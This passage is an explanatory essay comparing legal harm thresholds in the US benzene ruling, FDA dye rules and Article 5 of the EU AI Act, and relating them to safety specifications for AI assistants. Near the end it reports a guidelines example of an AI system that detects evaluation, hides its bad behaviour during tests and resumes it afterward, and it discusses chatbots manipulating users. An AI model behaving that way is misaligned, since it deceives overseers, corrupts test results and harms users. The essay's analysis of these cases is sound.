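The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 allows the US government to set standards that are "reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe or healthful employment", but it does not define "safe". In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) lowered the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Studies had shown that benzene causes leukaemia at high concentrations. OSHA had no evidence of a case at 10 parts per million, but it assumed that any exposure to a carcinogen carries some risk unless someone proves otherwise. It therefore thought the law required the lowest limit that industry could technically and economically achieve.

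The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the new limit in 1980. Justice Stevens, joined on this point by three other justices, wrote that "safe" is "not the equivalent of 'risk-free'". Driving a car and breathing city air both carry some risk, but people don't consider them unsafe. OSHA therefore had to find that a workplace posed a significant risk before it could regulate.

This is the contextual reading, but only four of the nine justices adopted it, and four others dissented. The fifth vote against the limit came from Justice Rehnquist, who objected that for substances with no known safe level, the law gave OSHA no indication of how safe a workplace should be. In his view, Congress had left OSHA a choice that Congress should have made itself. The same objection could be made to a rule that says "no harmful replies" and leaves the threshold to the testers.

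Stevens based part of his argument for a significant-risk requirement on the word "harmful", since the relevant section covers "harmful physical agents" and not physical agents in general. This argument is not strong on its own, because the any-harm reading would also exclude agents that do no harm. The history of the law gave him better evidence. An early draft would have protected workers from "any" impairment of health, but Congress changed "any" to "material" after Senator Dominick asked whether employers in Florida would have to protect their staff from mosquitoes.

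The government reasonably replied that the amendment excluded minor harms, such as mosquito bites, but not small risks of serious ones, and leukaemia is plainly a material impairment. On this view the law has a contextual standard for severity and a minimum standard for probability. Stevens answered that Congress had recognised no workplace could be entirely free of risk. He added that OSHA had applied its own interpretation inconsistently. It did not require medical examinations for workers exposed to benzene below 0.5 parts per million, although on its own assumptions some of them were at risk.

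### How much risk is significant?

Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion risk of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant. If the odds are one in a thousand that regularly inhaling petrol vapour will be fatal, he wrote, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant. Only two other justices joined this part of his opinion. The two risks differ by a factor of a million, and the limit the FDA wanted for dyes, one in a million, is exactly halfway between them on a logarithmic scale.

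The benzene figures fall inside this gap too. An industry witness estimated that existing exposures would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. That is one death a year for every 90,000 workers, or a risk of one in 2,000 for each worker over a working life of 45 years. This is half the risk that Stevens thought a reasonable person might act on. The court expressed no opinion on whether such a risk would be significant, because OSHA had rejected the estimate and made no finding of its own.

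The two examples also use different units. One in a billion is the risk from a single drink, whereas one in a thousand is the risk from breathing the vapour regularly. Somebody who drinks water five times a day for 70 years has about 128,000 drinks. If each carried an independent risk of one in a billion, the total risk would be about one in 7,800, far above the FDA's proposed limit. A risk that is clearly insignificant per drink may be debatable per lifetime. A standard for an AI assistant has the same problem if it doesn't specify whether it applies to a message, a conversation or a year of use.

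The contextual reading also made the burden of proof matter. Nobody could show how many cases of leukaemia exposure at 10 parts per million would cause, or that it would cause none. OSHA's policy put the burden on industry, so the lack of evidence favoured a stricter limit, but Stevens required OSHA to show that a significant risk was more likely than not. The old limit therefore remained in force, and workers bore the risk that it was too lenient. Stevens softened this requirement by allowing OSHA to make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them.

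The laws differed in their wording and in how much they left to the agency, so the two cases do not show that American judges simply became stricter. In 1987, the year of the dye case, the same appeals court held that a law requiring "an ample margin of safety" for air pollution did not demand zero risk, citing the benzene decision.

### "Significant harm" in the EU's AI Act

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits the use of AI systems that deploy subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only under several conditions. The techniques must have the aim or effect of "materially distorting" people's behaviour by "appreciably impairing" their ability to make an informed decision. They must also lead people to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes or is "reasonably likely" to cause "significant harm".

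Each of those four phrases contains a contextual standard, and a practice must meet all four to be prohibited. An assistant does not violate this article if it manipulates users strongly but wastes only a few minutes of their time, or if it gives honest advice with terrible results. Because the prohibition applies only to manipulation that is both effective and seriously harmful, it is little evidence of what "manipulative" means on its own.

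The Act does not define "significant harm". The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, which date from February 2025, leave it to a case-by-case assessment and list what authorities should consider:

- how severe the harm is, including when several kinds of harm combine
- the context, and whether harms accumulate over time
- how intense the harm is and how many people it affects
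- whether the people affected are vulnerable, as children and some disabled people are
- how long the harm lasts and whether it is reversible

Significant physical harm includes injuries, deaths and the destruction of property. Bruises and temporary discomfort normally fall below the threshold, but they may reach it if the victims are children or the harm occurs often. An assistant may not have information about whether a user is a child or a patient is frail.

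The European Commission considers whether a harm affects many people, but it also always requires the effects on individuals to be "material and significant". Suppose a shopping assistant manipulates a million users into spending two euros each on something useless. Together they lose two million euros, but no user loses a significant amount. The requirement about individuals seems to put this case below the threshold, however many users there are. A developer who measures average or total harm could therefore reach a different verdict from an authority that looks at individuals.

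The guidelines also give authorities two considerations that conflict in borderline cases, and neither determines where the threshold lies. Authorities should interpret the prohibitions narrowly because violations carry the highest fines in the Act, up to 35 million euros or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But they should take indirect and long-term harms into account as well as immediate ones, because the Act also aims at a high level of protection.

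When a system affects a group, the authorities ask how it would influence an average member of that group, a comparison the guidelines borrow from consumer law. If the system tailors its messages to each user, the authorities may consider specific people instead. A message that wouldn't influence the average adult can then count as manipulation because of its effect on one lonely user.

The AI Act leaves other EU law in force, so a practice that causes too little harm to be prohibited by Article 5 may still break the rules on consumer protection, data protection or discrimination.

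### From the law to a developer's own rules

The prohibition also applies to developers of general-purpose systems. The European Commission expects a company that offers a chatbot to build in safeguards against manipulation that could cause significant harm, and to exclude prohibited uses in its terms of use. In one of the guidelines' examples, a well-being chatbot pushes users to exercise without rest or water, which can be expected to give some of them a heart attack or another serious illness. The company did not intend this harm, but the chatbot is prohibited if the company has not taken appropriate measures to prevent it. Two chatbots with the same tendency could therefore be treated differently because one company took more care.

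When a developer copies the legal phrase into a specification, as in "the assistant must not cause significant harm by manipulating users", its meaning remains uncertain. An authority can settle the meaning after the event by examining a particular case, but a tester who checks an assistant before its release has no such case. The guidelines' list of factors mainly helps the tester decide what to measure. It does not specify, for instance, how much lower the threshold should be for children.

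The developer can also choose a stricter rule than the law requires, and one of the guidelines' examples suggests where that would be sensible. In it, a system learns to detect when someone is evaluating it, stops its bad behaviour and resumes it after the test. Article 5 may prohibit this deception if it is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. But if the system behaves differently during tests, every measured value of h is in doubt, including the values that would show whether the harm is significant. A ban on any such deception, however slight its known effects, is therefore easier to justify than a ban on any emotional appeal in ordinary conversation. Users can also easily do without the deception, as they can with a food dye.

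The table compares the standards in the three laws. It separates the two tests for dyes because Red No. 3 passed one and failed the other.

| Rule | Word that sets the standard | Reading | Who sets the standard | What happens below it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaney Clause for dyes | "induce" cancer | any-harm, for cancer only | Congress | the dye must still pass the ordinary safety test |
| Ordinary safety test for dyes | "reasonable certainty of no harm" | mixed: no harm, but some uncertainty allowed | the FDA | the FDA may list the dye, unless it causes cancer |
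| Occupational Safety and Health Act | "safe" | contextual | OSHA, which must first find a significant risk | OSHA may not impose a stricter limit |
| AI Act, Article 5, on manipulation | "significant" harm | contextual | national authorities, case by case | other EU law still applies |
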